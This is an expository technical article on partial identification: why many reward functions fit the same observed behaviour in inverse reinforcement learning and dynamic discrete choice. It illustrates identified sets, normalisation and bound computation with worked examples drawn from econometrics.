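# Identified sets and the reward functions that fit the same observed behaviour

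## Rewards, behaviour and the question of identification

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of inferring an agent's aims from its behaviour. The agent may be a person, an animal, a firm or a machine. A reward function represents its aims by assigning a number to each action in each situation, and the agent acts to collect a large total over time. Economists study almost the same problem, which they call dynamic discrete choice, and speak of utilities or payoffs instead of rewards. In both fields the observer sees the situations and the actions but never the rewards.

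Suppose that an observer watches such an agent for ever, records everything correctly, and knows exactly how the environment responds to each action. The observer still cannot tell which reward function the agent pursues, because many reward functions produce the same behaviour. The extreme case is a reward of zero everywhere, which makes every action equally good, so any behaviour is optimal. Less trivial rewards raise the same difficulty. The observer can at best recover the set of all reward functions that fit the behaviour, which statisticians call an identified set.

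The course page *Rust 1987* describes how Harold Zurcher, who looked after the Madison Bus Company's fleet, decided in each period whether to keep or replace each bus's engine. Maintenance costs rise with an engine's mileage, while a new engine is expensive but makes the bus as good as new. If Zurcher usually replaces engines at a certain mileage, he must prefer replacement at that point. But an observer cannot tell from his choices how much of that preference comes from this month's repair bill and how much from the trouble he expects later. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (Cao, Cohen and Szpruch, 2021) attributes the whole difficulty to the fact that a choice reflects the sum of the immediate reward and the value of the future, and the observer sees only the effect of that sum.

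For some purposes this ambiguity hardly matters. An observer can imitate Zurcher at the same depot by copying how often he replaces engines at each mileage, without knowing his reward function. But predicting what he would do with a different kind of engine takes more than a record of his habits. Cao and colleagues connect this to Robert Lucas's 1976 argument that people's decision rules shift when their circumstances do, so a rule fitted to the old circumstances may fail in the new ones. Even then the observer may not need the true reward. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, point out that ambiguity does no harm when every reward function that fits leads to the same result in the application at hand.

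### Where the question comes from

Cao and colleagues trace the problem to Rudolf Kalman, who asked in 1964 whether one could recover the coefficients of a quadratic cost function by observing the control policy that minimises it. Economists, including Thomas Sargent in his work on the demand for labour, took up related questions in the 1970s.

The standard reference in the econometrics of dynamic choice is Rust (1994), *Structural estimation of markov decision processes*, a chapter of the *Handbook of Econometrics*. Magnac and Thesmar (2002), in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, credit it with the result that models of this kind are generically not identified, and they determine exactly how much the data leave unidentified. Rust restated his result in lecture slides, *Inverse Problems and Nonparametric Identification of Dynamic Structural Models* (2003). Even if the observer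 fixes the discount factor (the weight on later rewards) and the distribution of the influences on choice that only the agent sees, a continuum of utility functions is consistent with the same choice probabilities.

Machine learning researchers took up the problem a few years after Rust's chapter. The usual starting point is Russell (1998), *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, a three-page conference contribution that Cao and colleagues credit with the observation that the problem is ill-posed. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, then gave the problem its first full treatment. They characterised the set of all reward functions for which a given behaviour is optimal, and called the large size of this set "degeneracy". To select a single reward function from the set, they proposed heuristics that pick one under which the observed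 behaviour beats the alternatives by as much as possible.

Such a heuristic gives an answer, but the preference for a wide margin comes from the researcher, not from the agent's behaviour. Skalse and colleagues instead state their assumptions and describe everything that remains possible under them, an approach they borrow from the econometric work of Charles Manski and Elie Tamer.

### Identification and estimation

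Identification concerns what could be learned from unlimited data, whereas estimation concerns what can be learned from a finite sample. The two are easy to confuse because in the most familiar statistical problems unlimited data would determine every quantity of interest.

Rust's slides begin with a familiar problem, in which an observer wants to learn an unknown distribution from random draws. For any value x, the observer computes the share of draws at or below x, which converges to the true probability as the draws accumulate. This method works because each distribution corresponds to exactly one set of these probabilities. Rewards and behaviour lack this one-to-one correspondence. The observer can estimate behaviour as precisely as the sample allows, but several reward functions fit each behaviour.

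It is easy to estimate how often an agent takes an action in a given situation. Cao and colleagues divide the number of times the agent took the action there by the number of times it was there. If the agent took the action on 700 of 1,000 visits, the estimate is 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.014. With 100,000 visits, the standard error falls to about 0.0014. But if two reward functions both imply a probability of 0.7, the extra 99,000 visits do not help distinguish between them.

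The same counting works for the environment, using how often each action in each situation led to each possible next situation. Both sets of estimates converge only if every situation and every action keeps coming up. An agent meets this condition if it occasionally tries every action and its environment lets it get from any situation to any other. An agent that always takes its best action may not, because it can settle into one part of its environment and leave the rest unvisited. Theorists usually avoid this complication by assuming that the observer fully knows the behaviour and the environment, and then ask what remains unknown about the reward.

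Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, discusses identification before estimators because when two reward functions imply the same distribution of data, no procedure that uses only those data can tell them apart. Kang calls this failure "a fact about the model" rather than a quirk of some estimator. A program may still return one reward function, and nearly the same one from every large sample. This stability is weak evidence that the program has found the agent's reward, because it may come entirely from the program's rule for choosing among the candidates. Skalse and colleagues leave to future work the question of how much a finite data set of a given size reveals.

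### Markov decision processes

The standard mathematical setting for all this is the Markov decision process. It consists of

- a set of states, the situations in which the agent can find itself;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities T(s′ | s, a), the chance that action a in state s leads to state s′;
- a reward function r(s, a);
- a discount factor γ, at least 0 and less than 1, the weight on reward one step later.

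"Markov" means that the probability of each possible next state depends only on the current state and action. In the bus example, the state is the engine's mileage, and the actions are to keep the engine or replace it. A policy, written π(a | s), describes the agent's behaviour by giving the probability that it takes each action in each state.

The agent cares about the expected value of the discounted sum

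r(s₀, a₀) + γ r(s₁, a₁) + γ² r(s₂, a₂) + …

where s₀ and a₀ are the first state and action, and so on. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value, and a reward of 1 on every step for ever adds up to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Econometricians usually write β for the discount factor, and so does Kang.

Some authors, including Skalse and colleagues, let the reward depend on the next state as well. This adds nothing while the environment stays fixed, because replacing r(s, a, s′) with its average over the possible next states leaves the expected total reward unchanged. When the environment changes, the averages change too, and the two formulations are no longer equivalent.

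Two functions describe how well the agent does under a policy π. The value function V(s) is the expected discounted sum for an agent that starts in state s and follows π. The action value Q(s, a) is the expected discounted sum for an agent that takes action a first and follows π from then on. The two depend on each other:

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ Σ T(s′ | s, a) V(s′), summing over the next states s′

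V(s) = Σ π(a | s) Q(s, a), summing over the actions a

This pair of equations is the Bellman equation. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to, and the value of a state is the average value of its actions, weighted by how often the agent takes them.

A machine with a single state and one button shows how the equation works. Each press gives a reward of 1, the agent always presses, and γ = 0.9. Then V = 1 + 0.9V, so V = 10. If the agent skips one press, gets no reward for that step, and then goes back to pressing, the action value of skipping is 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. This is 1 less than the value of pressing because the agent misses one reward.

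For an agent that always acts optimally, V(s) is the largest of the action values in state s, rather than their average. Given the reward function, these equations have exactly one solution for V and Q, although two actions may tie for best. IRL instead starts with the policy and has to find a reward function r that could have led to it.

### From values to choices

To reason from a policy back to a reward, the observer needs a behavioural model: an assumption about how the agent turns action values into choices. The simplest is that the agent always takes an action with the highest Q. The main alternative is that it takes better actions more often, according to the softmax rule

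π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/λ) / Σ exp(Q(s, b)/λ), summing over all actions b

where the positive number λ measures how noisy the choices are. With two actions and λ = 1, an advantage of 1 in action value makes the agent choose the better action about 73% of the time. As λ shrinks, the agent comes closer to always choosing the best action. Versions of the softmax model differ in how Q allows for the agent's own noise at later steps.

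Economists and computer scientists arrived at the softmax rule by different routes. In dynamic discrete choice, the agent always takes the option that is best for it at that moment, but each option carries a random bonus or penalty that the agent sees and the observer does not. In maximum-entropy IRL, there are no such hidden bonuses or penalties, and the agent gets an extra reward for keeping its choices varied. Kang proves that when the hidden bonuses and penalties follow a Gumbel distribution centred on zero, and the size of the extra reward matches their spread, the two models imply the same policy and the same distribution of states and actions. An observer therefore cannot tell from behaviour which model is true, and identification results in one field carry over to the other.

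Researchers who use either behavioural model normally also assume that the agent knows how its environment works. Magnac and Thesmar explicitly assume that agents' expectations match the true transition probabilities, and they call this assumption quite strong. If Zurcher had overestimated how fast old engines fail, an observer who made this assumption would mistake his error for a dislike of breakdowns.

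### A world with two states

The smallest useful example has two states, A and B, and two deterministic actions, "stay" and "move". Staying keeps the agent where it is, and moving takes it to the other state. The discount factor is 0.9. A reward function for this world is a list of four numbers.

| State | Action | Next state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | stay | A | r(A, stay) |
| A | move | B | r(A, move) |
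| B | stay | B | r(B, stay) |
| B | move | A | r(B, move) |

Because nothing in the transitions is random, the action values take a simple form:

Q(A, stay) = r(A, stay) + 0.9 V(A)

Q(A, move) = r(A, move) + 0.9 V(B)

Q(B, stay) = r(B, stay) + 0.9 V(B)

Q(B, move) = r(B, move) + 0.9 V(A)

The observer knows the transitions and the discount factor, and also λ if the agent follows the softmax rule. By watching the agent indefinitely, the observer learns the probability that it stays when in A and the probability that it stays when in B. The probabilities of moving give no further information, because the probabilities of staying and moving sum to one in each state. The observer therefore has two observed numbers from which to infer four unknown rewards.

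Cao and colleagues give the general count of unknowns and observations for softmax behaviour. With n states and k actions, there are n × k unknown rewards. The observer learns k − 1 independent probabilities in each state, or n × (k − 1) in total, which leaves n quantities free, one for each state. For example, ten states and four actions give 40 unknowns and 30 observed numbers, a shortfall of 10. Giving the agent more actions does not reduce the shortfall, because each new action in a state adds one probability to observe and one reward to find.

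Counting unknowns is a heuristic that suggests how large the ambiguity is without showing which reward functions fit the behaviour. It suits an agent whose choice probabilities lie strictly between 0 and 1. If the agent always takes its one best action, the two observed probabilities in the two-state world are each 0 or 1. They show which action has the higher value in each state but not by how much, so the observer has two inequalities where the softmax rule would give two equations.

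The count also depends on the observer knowing the agent's discount factor γ, which is often doubtful in practice. Magnac and Thesmar show that for any discount factor, some set of utility functions will reproduce the same choice probabilities. If γ were unknown, the two-state world would have five unknowns and still only two observed numbers.

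## What an identified set is, and what "up to equivalence" means

An observer needs an exact definition of "fit" to describe the reward functions that fit an agent's behaviour. Statisticians developed one without considering rewards.

Let θ be the parameter, meaning whatever the observer wants to learn: a single number, a list of rewards or a whole function. A model supplies a map f that takes each possible value of θ to the distribution of data which that value would produce. The observer knows the true distribution of the data, P, and makes assumptions that confine θ to some set C. The identified set is

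{θ in C : f(θ) = P}

The observer finds every parameter value that f sends to P (the preimage of P) and keeps those that satisfy the assumptions. If exactly one value remains, θ is point identified. In the two-state world, θ is the list of four rewards, f combines the Bellman equation with the softmax rule, and P is given by the two probabilities of staying.

The observer often cares less about θ than about some quantity that depends on it. *A general theory of identification* (Basse and Bojinov, 2020) defines the identified set for any such quantity, under the name "identification region", as the set of all values the quantity takes as θ ranges over the values that fit.

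The definition takes P as known, which Lewbel (2018), in *The Identification Zoo*, calls somewhat circular. We have to assume that an observer can learn one thing in order to define what they can learn about another. In the two-state world, we assume that the observer can learn the two probabilities of staying.

### A survey with missing answers

The standard illustration goes back to Charles Manski, who in 1989 considered the probability that a person who is homeless today will have a home in six months. Interviewers can question a random sample of homeless people now but can find only some of them six months later. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (Molinari, 2020), a long review of the field, sets out Manski's solution with proofs. A yes-or-no survey is enough to show how the solution works.

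Suppose that researchers put a question to a very large random sample. 80% of the people answer, and 60% of those who answer say yes. Let q be the share of the non-responders who would have said yes. The share of yes in the whole population is then

0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × q = 0.48 + 0.2q

The researchers know nothing about q except that it lies between 0 and 1. The population share therefore lies between 0.48 and 0.68.

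If every non-responder would have said no, then q = 0 and the population share is 0.48. If every non-responder would have said yes, then q = 1 and the share is 0.68. The survey results would look the same for every q from 0 to 1, so the share could be anywhere from 0.48 to 0.68. Asking more people would not narrow this interval, because its width, 0.2, is the share of people who do not answer. Only a higher response rate or another kind of data would narrow it.

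Many reports of such a survey would give the figure as 60%. This assumes that non-responders are like responders, so that q = 0.6 and the population share is 0.48 + 0.12 = 0.60. Molinari calls this assumption non-refutable, because the survey results are compatible with it whatever the true q is. She adds that it may well fail in practice. People without a home, for instance, may be harder to find six months later than people with one.

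The interval is informative only because a yes-or-no answer has a smallest and a largest value. If the researchers had asked for a quantity that could be any real number, such as the profit or loss on an investment, a few extreme values among the non-responders could move the mean anywhere. Basse and Bojinov show that the mean's identified set is then the whole real line. Even so, the median can be bounded. When 80% respond, a formula given by Molinari implies that the population median lies between the 37.5th and the 62.5th percentile of the responders' values. The median is at the lower limit when the missing values are all lower than the responders' values. They then make up the lowest 20% of the population, so reaching the median takes another 30% of the population, which is 30/80, or 37.5%, of the responders.

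### Sharp sets and outer sets

An identified set is sharp if it contains no value that the data and assumptions could rule out. The definition above always gives a sharp set, but researchers often derive bounds by an easier method and then have to check that they are sharp. They do this by showing that each value within the bounds comes from some complete description of the population that satisfies the assumptions and produces the observed data. In the survey example, q = 0 and q = 1 gave such descriptions for the two ends of the interval.

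An outer set contains the whole sharp set and possibly other values. The interval from 0 to 1 is a trivial outer set for the share of yes. Less trivial outer sets are easy to mistake for sharp sets. In one of Molinari's examples, outcomes lie between 0 and 3, two thirds of people respond, and their outcomes are spread evenly over that range. By the survey argument, for any single threshold t in the range, the share of the population at or below t lies between 2t/9 and 2t/9 + 1/3. Each of these intervals is sharp on its own, and together they form a band.

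But some curves inside the band are impossible. One of them climbs from 5/9 at t = 1 to 6/9 at t = 2, which would put only one ninth of the population between 1 and 2, but the responders in that range alone make up two ninths. The band is an outer set for the distribution as a whole because it bounds the curve at each threshold separately and leaves out the connections between thresholds.

An outer set can still settle a question. If every value in an outer set for a policy's effect is positive, the effect is positive. But Molinari points out that an outer set gives weaker predictions than the identified set does, and a smaller chance of noticing that an assumption is false.

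### Credibility

There are many positions between knowing nothing about the non-responders and assuming that they are just like the responders. The table shows what some of these positions imply.

| Assumption about non-responders | Possible values of q | Population share of yes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 1 | 0.48 to 0.68 |
| No more likely to say yes than responders | 0 to 0.6 | 0.48 to 0.60 |
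| Within 10 percentage points of responders | 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.58 to 0.62 |
| The same as responders | 0.6 | 0.60 |

Manski argues that adding assumptions to reach tighter conclusions makes those conclusions less credible. An additional assumption can remove values from the identified set but never add any. It may also be false, so adding it cannot make it more likely that all the assumptions are true. Manski therefore recommends starting with what the data alone imply, then adding assumptions step by step and reporting how each one changes the set. Readers can then use the result from the last step whose assumptions they believe. Molinari stresses that this process may produce a single value, but that doing so is not its goal.

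Tjalling Koopmans and Olav Reiersøl raised the same concern in 1950. They wrote that assumptions should come from prior knowledge of the subject and from considerations of simplicity, and they warned against choosing a model because it makes the quantity of interest identifiable.

Even the first row of the table rests on the assumptions that the sample is random and that the people who answer tell the truth. Lewbel argues that identification always requires some kind of model, even in a pure experiment. Manski's advice is better read as a recommendation to start with the assumptions that are hardest to dispute.

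Researchers derived bounds of this kind well before Manski. Lewbel reports that Elie Tamer credits the first example of set identification to Ragnar Frisch, who in 1934 studied a straight-line relation between two variables, both measured with error. Error in the explanatory variable makes the fitted line too flat. Swapping the two variables and fitting the line the other way round makes it too steep, so the true slope lies between the two. Molinari also mentions earlier work on this problem by Corrado Gini in 1921. She regards Jacob Marschak and William Andrews (1944) as arguably the first to derive bounds from economic reasoning, which they did for production functions. Koopmans introduced the word "identifiability" in 1949. Manski's papers from 1989 onwards turned such isolated results into a general method.

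### Cells of equivalent values

Two parameter values are observationally equivalent if f maps them to the same distribution of data. This relation divides the parameter space into separate cells. An observer with unlimited data learns which cell contains the true value, but not where in the cell it lies.

In the survey, a full description of the population consists of the response rate, the share of yes among responders, and q. In the cell that matches the data, the response rate is 0.8, the share among responders is 0.6, and q can be anything from 0 to 1. The response rate is constant on this cell, so it is point identified even though the full description is not. By contrast, q takes every possible value in every cell. Basse and Bojinov call such a quantity strongly non-identifiable. The population share of yes varies within the cell, but only from 0.48 to 0.68. If everyone had responded,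 it too would have been constant on the cell. For this reason, Basse and Bojinov distinguish between quantities that are identifiable for particular data and quantities that are identifiable for any data.

Suppose an agent repeatedly chooses among three options, x, y and z, and ignores the future (γ = 0), so each option's action value is its reward. The agent follows the softmax rule with λ = 1 and picks x 70.5% of the time, y 26.0% and z 3.5%. The natural logarithm of the ratio between two of these frequencies equals the difference between the two options' rewards, so the observer concludes that x is worth 1 more than y, and y is worth 2 more than z. The rewards (3, 2, 0) fit, as do (13, 12, 10) and any others of the form (c + 3, c + 2, c), where c is any number.

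This cell is a line. Adding the same constant to every reward moves any point on the line to another point on it, and every point on the line can be reached this way. The rewards are therefore identified up to an additive constant. More generally, a parameter is identified up to a class of transformations when those transformations can turn each member of a cell into every other member, and into nothing outside the cell. Mathematicians call such a cell an orbit.

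The best-known case is utility. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that consistent preferences over gambles determine a utility function up to positive affine maps, which multiply every utility by the same positive number and add a constant. An observer who sees only which gambles the agent prefers cannot distinguish (3, 2, 0) from (13, 12, 10) or (6, 4, 0). The softmax frequencies do exclude (6, 4, 0), because doubling the rewards would make the agent pick x about 88% of the time.

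Suppose that the agent always takes its best option and the observer only sees it take x. This shows only that r(x) is at least as large as r(y) and r(z). The reward functions that fit form a wedge-shaped region bounded by these two inequalities. The region contains both (3, 2, 0) and (3, 0, 2), although no rescaling or added constant turns one into the other. Skalse and colleagues express their result for optimal behaviour in terms of transformations, but the permissible transformations depend on the starting reward function. With softmax behaviour, the same transformations are permissible for every starting reward function.

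A reward function with ties permits several behaviours, so f has no single output for it. For example, the rewards (0, 0, 0) satisfy the inequalities whichever option the agent takes. Econometricians call a model without a single output for each input incomplete. In such a model, the identified set consists of all reward functions that permit the observed behaviour, so the sets for different behaviours overlap and no longer divide the reward functions into separate cells. Skalse and colleagues avoid the problem by considering an agent that takes every optimal action with positive probability, so that its behaviour shows any ties.

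Assumptions can also select part of a cell. If the observer of the softmax agent knows that all rewards lie between 0 and 4, then (c + 3, c + 2, c) is possible only for c between 0 and 1. The identified set shrinks from a line to a segment, and it is no longer an orbit because adding a large enough constant to a member leads out of it. Separate ranges for each reward (3 to 4 for x, 2 to 3 for y and 0 to 1 for z) would misdescribe the segment. They allow (4, 2, 0), in which x is worth 2 more than y, but the observer knows that the difference is 1. Like the band in Molinari's example, the three ranges together are only an outer set.

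### Matching data to their use

Skalse and colleagues test whether a cell is too large for a given purpose by treating both the data and their use as functions of the reward function. The data source is a function f, so an observer with unlimited data sees f(R*), where R* is the true reward function. The use is a function g, which might return the best policy or a predicted choice.

A sensible learning algorithm ends up with some reward function R′ such that f(R′) = f(R*). R′ may differ from R*, but this does no harm if g(R′) = g(R*). Nobody can tell in advance which member of the cell the algorithm will find, or which one is true. The data source is therefore certain to suffice only if, for all reward functions R1 and R2,

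f(R1) = f(R2) implies g(R1) = g(R2)

In other words, g must be constant on every cell of f. When this holds, Skalse and colleagues say that f is no more ambiguous than g. If the observer already has the data, g only needs to be constant on the one cell that matches the data.

The table applies the test to the three options, assuming no ties. The columns on the right give three possible uses: finding the best option, predicting whether a noise-free agent would prefer y to a coin toss between x and z, and predicting how often an agent with known λ would pick each option.

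| What the observer sees | Changes to the rewards that leave it the same | Best option | Coin toss or y | Frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax frequencies, known λ | Adding a constant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Noise-free preferences over gambles | Positive affine maps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Noise-free ranking of the options | Anything that keeps the order | Yes | No | No |
| Noise-free top choice | Anything that keeps the same option on top | Yes | No | No |

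The ranking fails in the coin-toss column because (3, 2, 0) and (3, 1, 0) put the options in the same order but lead to different choices between y and a coin toss over x and z. The coin toss is worth 1.5 on average under both, while y is worth 2 under the first and 1 under the second.

The noisy agent is the most informative, and Skalse and colleagues prove a similar result for people who compare pairs of behaviours. The cells are smaller when the comparisons contain softmax noise than when they contain none, because the frequency of mistakes shows how far apart two rewards are, whereas a flawless comparison shows only which is larger. They caution that this relies heavily on the exact form of the noise and on unlimited data. Many other kinds of noise would not reveal the size of the difference.

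Ordering data sources by ambiguity saves work, because anything computed from an object is at least as ambiguous as the object itself. If the ranking cannot settle the coin-toss question, neither can the top choice, which can be read off the ranking. Likewise, once researchers know that the action values are too ambiguous for some purpose, they do not need to examine the policies that can be computed from them.

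Some pairs of sources cannot be ranked in this order. Suppose one observer sees the softmax agent choose only between x and y, and another sees it choose only between y and z. Each learns a difference that the other does not. If they pool their data, they learn both differences, and the remaining rewards are those in the matching cells of both sources. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two such sources leaves less ambiguity than either alone.

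The test gives the same negative answer whether the members of a cell lead to slightly different results or to opposite ones. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, therefore add a measure of size. Given a distance measure on reward functions, they define the diameter of a cell as the greatest distance between any two of its members. They note that diameter does not capture everything. One source may have smaller cells than another throughout, yet there may be a question that only the other can be used to answer.

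### Normalisation and restriction

An observer who has narrowed the rewards down to (c + 3, c + 2, c) and wants to report just one of them usually sets r(z) = 0, which gives (3, 2, 0). This is a normalisation, a convention that picks exactly one member from each cell. Gao (2026), in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*, proves that a proper normalisation does not change the identified set of any quantity. The difference between r(x) and r(y) is 1 before and after. The level of r(x) could still be anything, even though the reported value is 3.

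Percentage comparisons between rewards depend on where zero is set. With rewards of (3, 2, 0), x appears to be worth 50% more than y, but with (13, 12, 10) the figure is about 8%. Gao compares this to temperature. A rise from 1°C to 11°C is an increase of 1,000% in Celsius, 53% in Fahrenheit and 3.6% in Kelvin. The warming is the same in each case, but the percentages differ because each scale puts zero at a different temperature.

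A restriction, by contrast, is a claim about the world. The same equation can be either. "r(z) = 0" is a normalisation if the observer adopts it for convenience, and a restriction if the observer means that doing nothing is worth nothing to the agent. Gao would count two reward functions as interchangeable only if replacing one with the other preserves the model's assumptions as well as the data. If the model assumes that rewards lie between 0 and 4, for example, adding 10 to every reward leaves the behaviour the same but breaks the assumption.

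Whether an assumption is a normalisation or a restriction also depends on the data. Suppose the observer sets r(z) = 0 and r(y) = 1. If the data are preferences over gambles and the agent prefers y to z, this is still a normalisation, because the zero point and the scale are both free. If the data are softmax frequencies, it is a restriction. The frequencies in the example imply that y is worth 2 more than z, so no reward function in that cell satisfies both equations.

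Economists have made this mistake in practice. Gao describes work by Francesco Agostinelli and Matthew Wiswall, and by Joachim Freyberger, on models of how skills develop over time. Nobody observes skill directly, so researchers fix its scale by convention, often separately in each period. This is harmless if the model allows skills to develop in any way. But some common formulas for skill development already link the scale in one period to the scale in the next. Fixing the scale again then adds an assumption that may be false and can bias the estimates. In dynamic discrete choice, researchers often set the utility of one action to zero in every state, and Gao notes that this is well known not to be harmless either. It can affect predictions about a changed environment.

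With a finite sample, even a legitimate normalisation, if poorly chosen, can split a confidence interval into separate pieces and give a very misleading picture of the statistical uncertainty, as James Hamilton, Daniel Waggoner and Tao Zha warn in *Normalization in econometrics*.

### Confidence sets, posteriors and empty sets

A confidence set allows for sampling error, which an identified set by definition leaves out. If the researchers had asked only 1,000 people, each end of the interval from 0.48 to 0.68 would have a standard error of about 0.015, and a 95% confidence set would run from roughly 0.45 to 0.71. As the sample grows, the confidence set shrinks towards the identified set but no further.

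A Bayesian posterior also differs in that it attaches probabilities to the values inside the set. A researcher who starts out thinking that every q is equally likely, whatever the responders say, will conclude that every population share from 0.48 to 0.68 is equally likely. A colleague who starts out fairly sure that q is close to 0.6 will end up fairly sure that the share is close to 0.60. Both have seen the same unlimited data, and collecting more would not bring them to agree, because the data determine only the cell, and the relative weights of the values within it come entirely from the prior. The identified set attaches no weights, so it gives no reason to think its midpoint more probable than its ends.

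Sometimes no value fits. If the researchers also assume, based on an old census, that the population share of yes is 0.70, the identified set is empty. At least one assumption must then be false, but the data do not show which. The census may be out of date, the sample may not be random, or some people may have said no when they meant yes. The same can happen with rewards. If the observer of the softmax agent assumes that λ = 1 and that all rewards lie between 0 and 2, the frequencies then imply that x is worth 3 more than z, so no reward function fits. The range may be wrong, or λ may be. With λ = 0.5, the same frequencies would imply a difference of 1.5, which the range allows.

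Data can refute an assumption in this way only if the assumption excludes some cell entirely. The assumption that x is worth more than y excludes every cell in which x is not worth more, so the observer can check it. The assumption that non-responders are like responders excludes no cell, because every cell in the survey example contains a population for which it is true. A non-empty set does not confirm the assumptions either. Skalse and Abate consider an observer who assumes one behavioural model while the agent follows another. If some reward function reproduces the behaviour under the wrong model, the observer will find a non-empty set, but it might not contain the true reward function.

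## How identified sets are computed and estimated

A researcher can use the definition of an identified set to check whether a given value belongs to it. But most identified sets have infinitely many members, so checking values one at a time can't recover the whole set. In the survey with missing answers, a formula gave both ends of the set. Other models require optimisation, and the hardest require a search. The computation decreases as the researcher knows more about the shape of the set in advance.

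### Closed-form bounds

An identified set can be computed with a formula when the observer can work out which values of the missing information would make the answer as large or as small as possible. Suppose half of a group of jobseekers chose to take a training course, and 60% of those who took it later found work, compared with 40% of those who didn't. Because people chose for themselves, the two halves may differ in other ways. The observer sees each person's outcome either with training or without it, but never both.

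The effect of training is lowest if everyone who took the course would have found work without it, and nobody who skipped it would have found work by taking it. The employment rate would then be 30% if everyone trained and 70% if nobody did, a difference of −40 percentage points. The opposite extreme gives rates of 80% and 20%, a difference of +60 points. The average effect lies somewhere in this range, which for a yes-or-no outcome is always 100 points wide and always contains zero, so determining whether training helps requires further assumptions.

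*Identification and Inference for Welfare Gains without Unconfoundedness* (Byambadalai, 2022) extends such bounds to the gain from replacing one rule for allocating training places with another. The gain is smallest when the people who get a place under the new rule benefit least and those who lose one would have benefited most. If 20% of people gain a place, another 20% lose theirs, and the interval from −0.4 to 0.6 applies to both groups, the change in the overall employment rate is at least 0.2 × (−0.4) − 0.2 × 0.6 = −0.2 and at most +0.2.

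Sometimes several formulas bound the same quantity. If training has the same average effect in two towns, and the data bound that effect between −0.4 and 0.6 in one and between −0.1 and 0.9 in the other, the effect must lie between −0.1 and 0.6. The lower end is the larger of the two lower bounds, and the upper end is the smaller of the two upper bounds. Choosing these is trivial when the distributions are known, but it causes problems when the observer has to estimate the bounds from a sample.

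### Linear programming

Suppose a person values an option with attributes (x₁, x₂) at θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂. The weights θ₁ and θ₂ are non-negative and sum to 1, and the person always chooses the option with the higher value. Each choice then gives the observer a linear inequality in the weights.

| Choice | What it implies | Limit on θ1 |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1) over (1, 2) | 3θ1 + θ2 ≥ θ1 + 2θ2 | θ1 ≥ 1/3 |
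| (1, 4) over (2, 2) | θ1 + 4θ2 ≥ 2θ1 + 2θ2 | θ1 ≤ 2/3 |

Substituting 1 − θ1 for θ2 gives the limits. After both choices, the identified set for θ1 is the interval from 1/3 to 2/3. This set is sharp because every weight in it would have led to the same two choices.

The observer now wants to know whether the person would prefer (5, 0) to (0, 4). The difference in value is 5θ1 − 4θ2, or 9θ1 − 4. It is −1 at θ1 = 1/3 and 2 at θ1 = 2/3, so it lies in [−1, 2] and its sign is not identified. A person with θ1 = 0.4 would take (0, 4), and one with θ1 = 0.5 would take (5, 0), yet both would have made the two observed choices.

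In general, θ is a list of unknowns, the restrictions are linear inequalities Mθ ≥ c, and the observer wants the range of a linear quantity p·θ. The inequalities describe a polyhedron, a region with flat sides. Given M, c and p, a linear-programming solver finds the smallest value of p·θ on this region, and a second run finds the largest. If both are finite, the identified set for p·θ is the whole interval between them, because the region contains the line segment between any two of its points, and p·θ takes every intermediate value along that segment. *The Linear Programming Approach to Partially Identified Models* (Voronin, 2025) lists many econometric models whose sharp bounds come from linear programs, including models of discrete choice and treatment effects.

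The solver also returns a weight for each inequality, and these weights prove that the bound is correct. Here the second choice implies 3θ1 ≤ 2. Multiplying this by its weight, 3, and subtracting 4 gives the upper bound, 9θ1 − 4 ≤ 2. The weight also shows how strongly the bound depends on that choice. If the inequality were 3θ1 ≤ 2.1, the upper bound would rise by 0.3. The first choice has a weight of zero because it doesn't affect the upper bound.

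Suppose the person then chooses (1, 3) over (4, 2). This requires θ1 + 3θ2 ≥ 4θ1 + 2θ2, or θ1 ≤ 1/4, which contradicts θ1 ≥ 1/3. The identified set is therefore empty, and the solver reports that the program is infeasible.

### Moment inequalities and criterion functions

Many models restrict averages in the population and do so in ways that are not linear in θ. Econometricians write such restrictions as moment inequalities:

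E[m_j(w, θ)] ≤ 0 for j = 1, …, J

Here w is the data on one randomly drawn observation, E is the population average, and each m_j is a known function. An equality can be written as two opposite inequalities. The identified set contains every θ that satisfies all J inequalities. It may be curved, have holes or fall into separate pieces, so two optimisations no longer describe it fully.

In 2002 Manski and Tamer proposed combining the inequalities into a single criterion function that measures how badly θ violates them. A common choice is

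q(θ) = Σ (max{0, E[m_j(w, θ)]} / σ_j)², summing over j

where σ_j is the standard deviation of m_j(w, θ). An inequality that holds contributes nothing, so q(θ) is zero exactly when θ belongs to the identified set. Victor Chernozhukov, Han Hong and Tamer built a general theory of estimation on this idea in 2007. To use it, a researcher supplies the functions m_j and the data, evaluates q at many values of θ, and keeps those at which it is zero.

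For the two-attribute example, leaving out the standard deviations, one criterion is

q(θ1) = (max{0, 1/3 − θ1})² + (max{0, θ1 − 2/3})²

The criterion is zero for θ1 from 1/3 to 2/3 and rises on either side, reaching about 0.018 at θ1 = 0.8. Adding the third choice adds the term (max{0, θ1 − 1/4})², which makes the criterion positive everywhere. Its minimum is at θ1 = 7/24, halfway between the conflicting limits of 1/4 and 1/3.

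A researcher who reports only the minimiser would give a weight of about 0.29 and might not notice that it contradicts two of the three choices. The minimiser also depends on the units of the violations. Measuring them by the loss of value in each choice, 1 − 3θ1 and 4θ1 − 1, moves it to 0.28. Rescaling an inequality never changes a non-empty identified set, but when the set is empty it changes which value minimises the violations. In samples, rescaling also affects how well a test detects false values of θ, which is why Molinari recommends dividing by the standard deviations.

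### Random sets and support functions

In an incomplete model, where one parameter value permits several outcomes, it is not obvious which moment inequalities to write down or when there are enough of them to make the identified set sharp. Random set theory provides a way to determine both. A random set is a set whose members depend on chance, such as the set of options that tie for best on a randomly chosen day.

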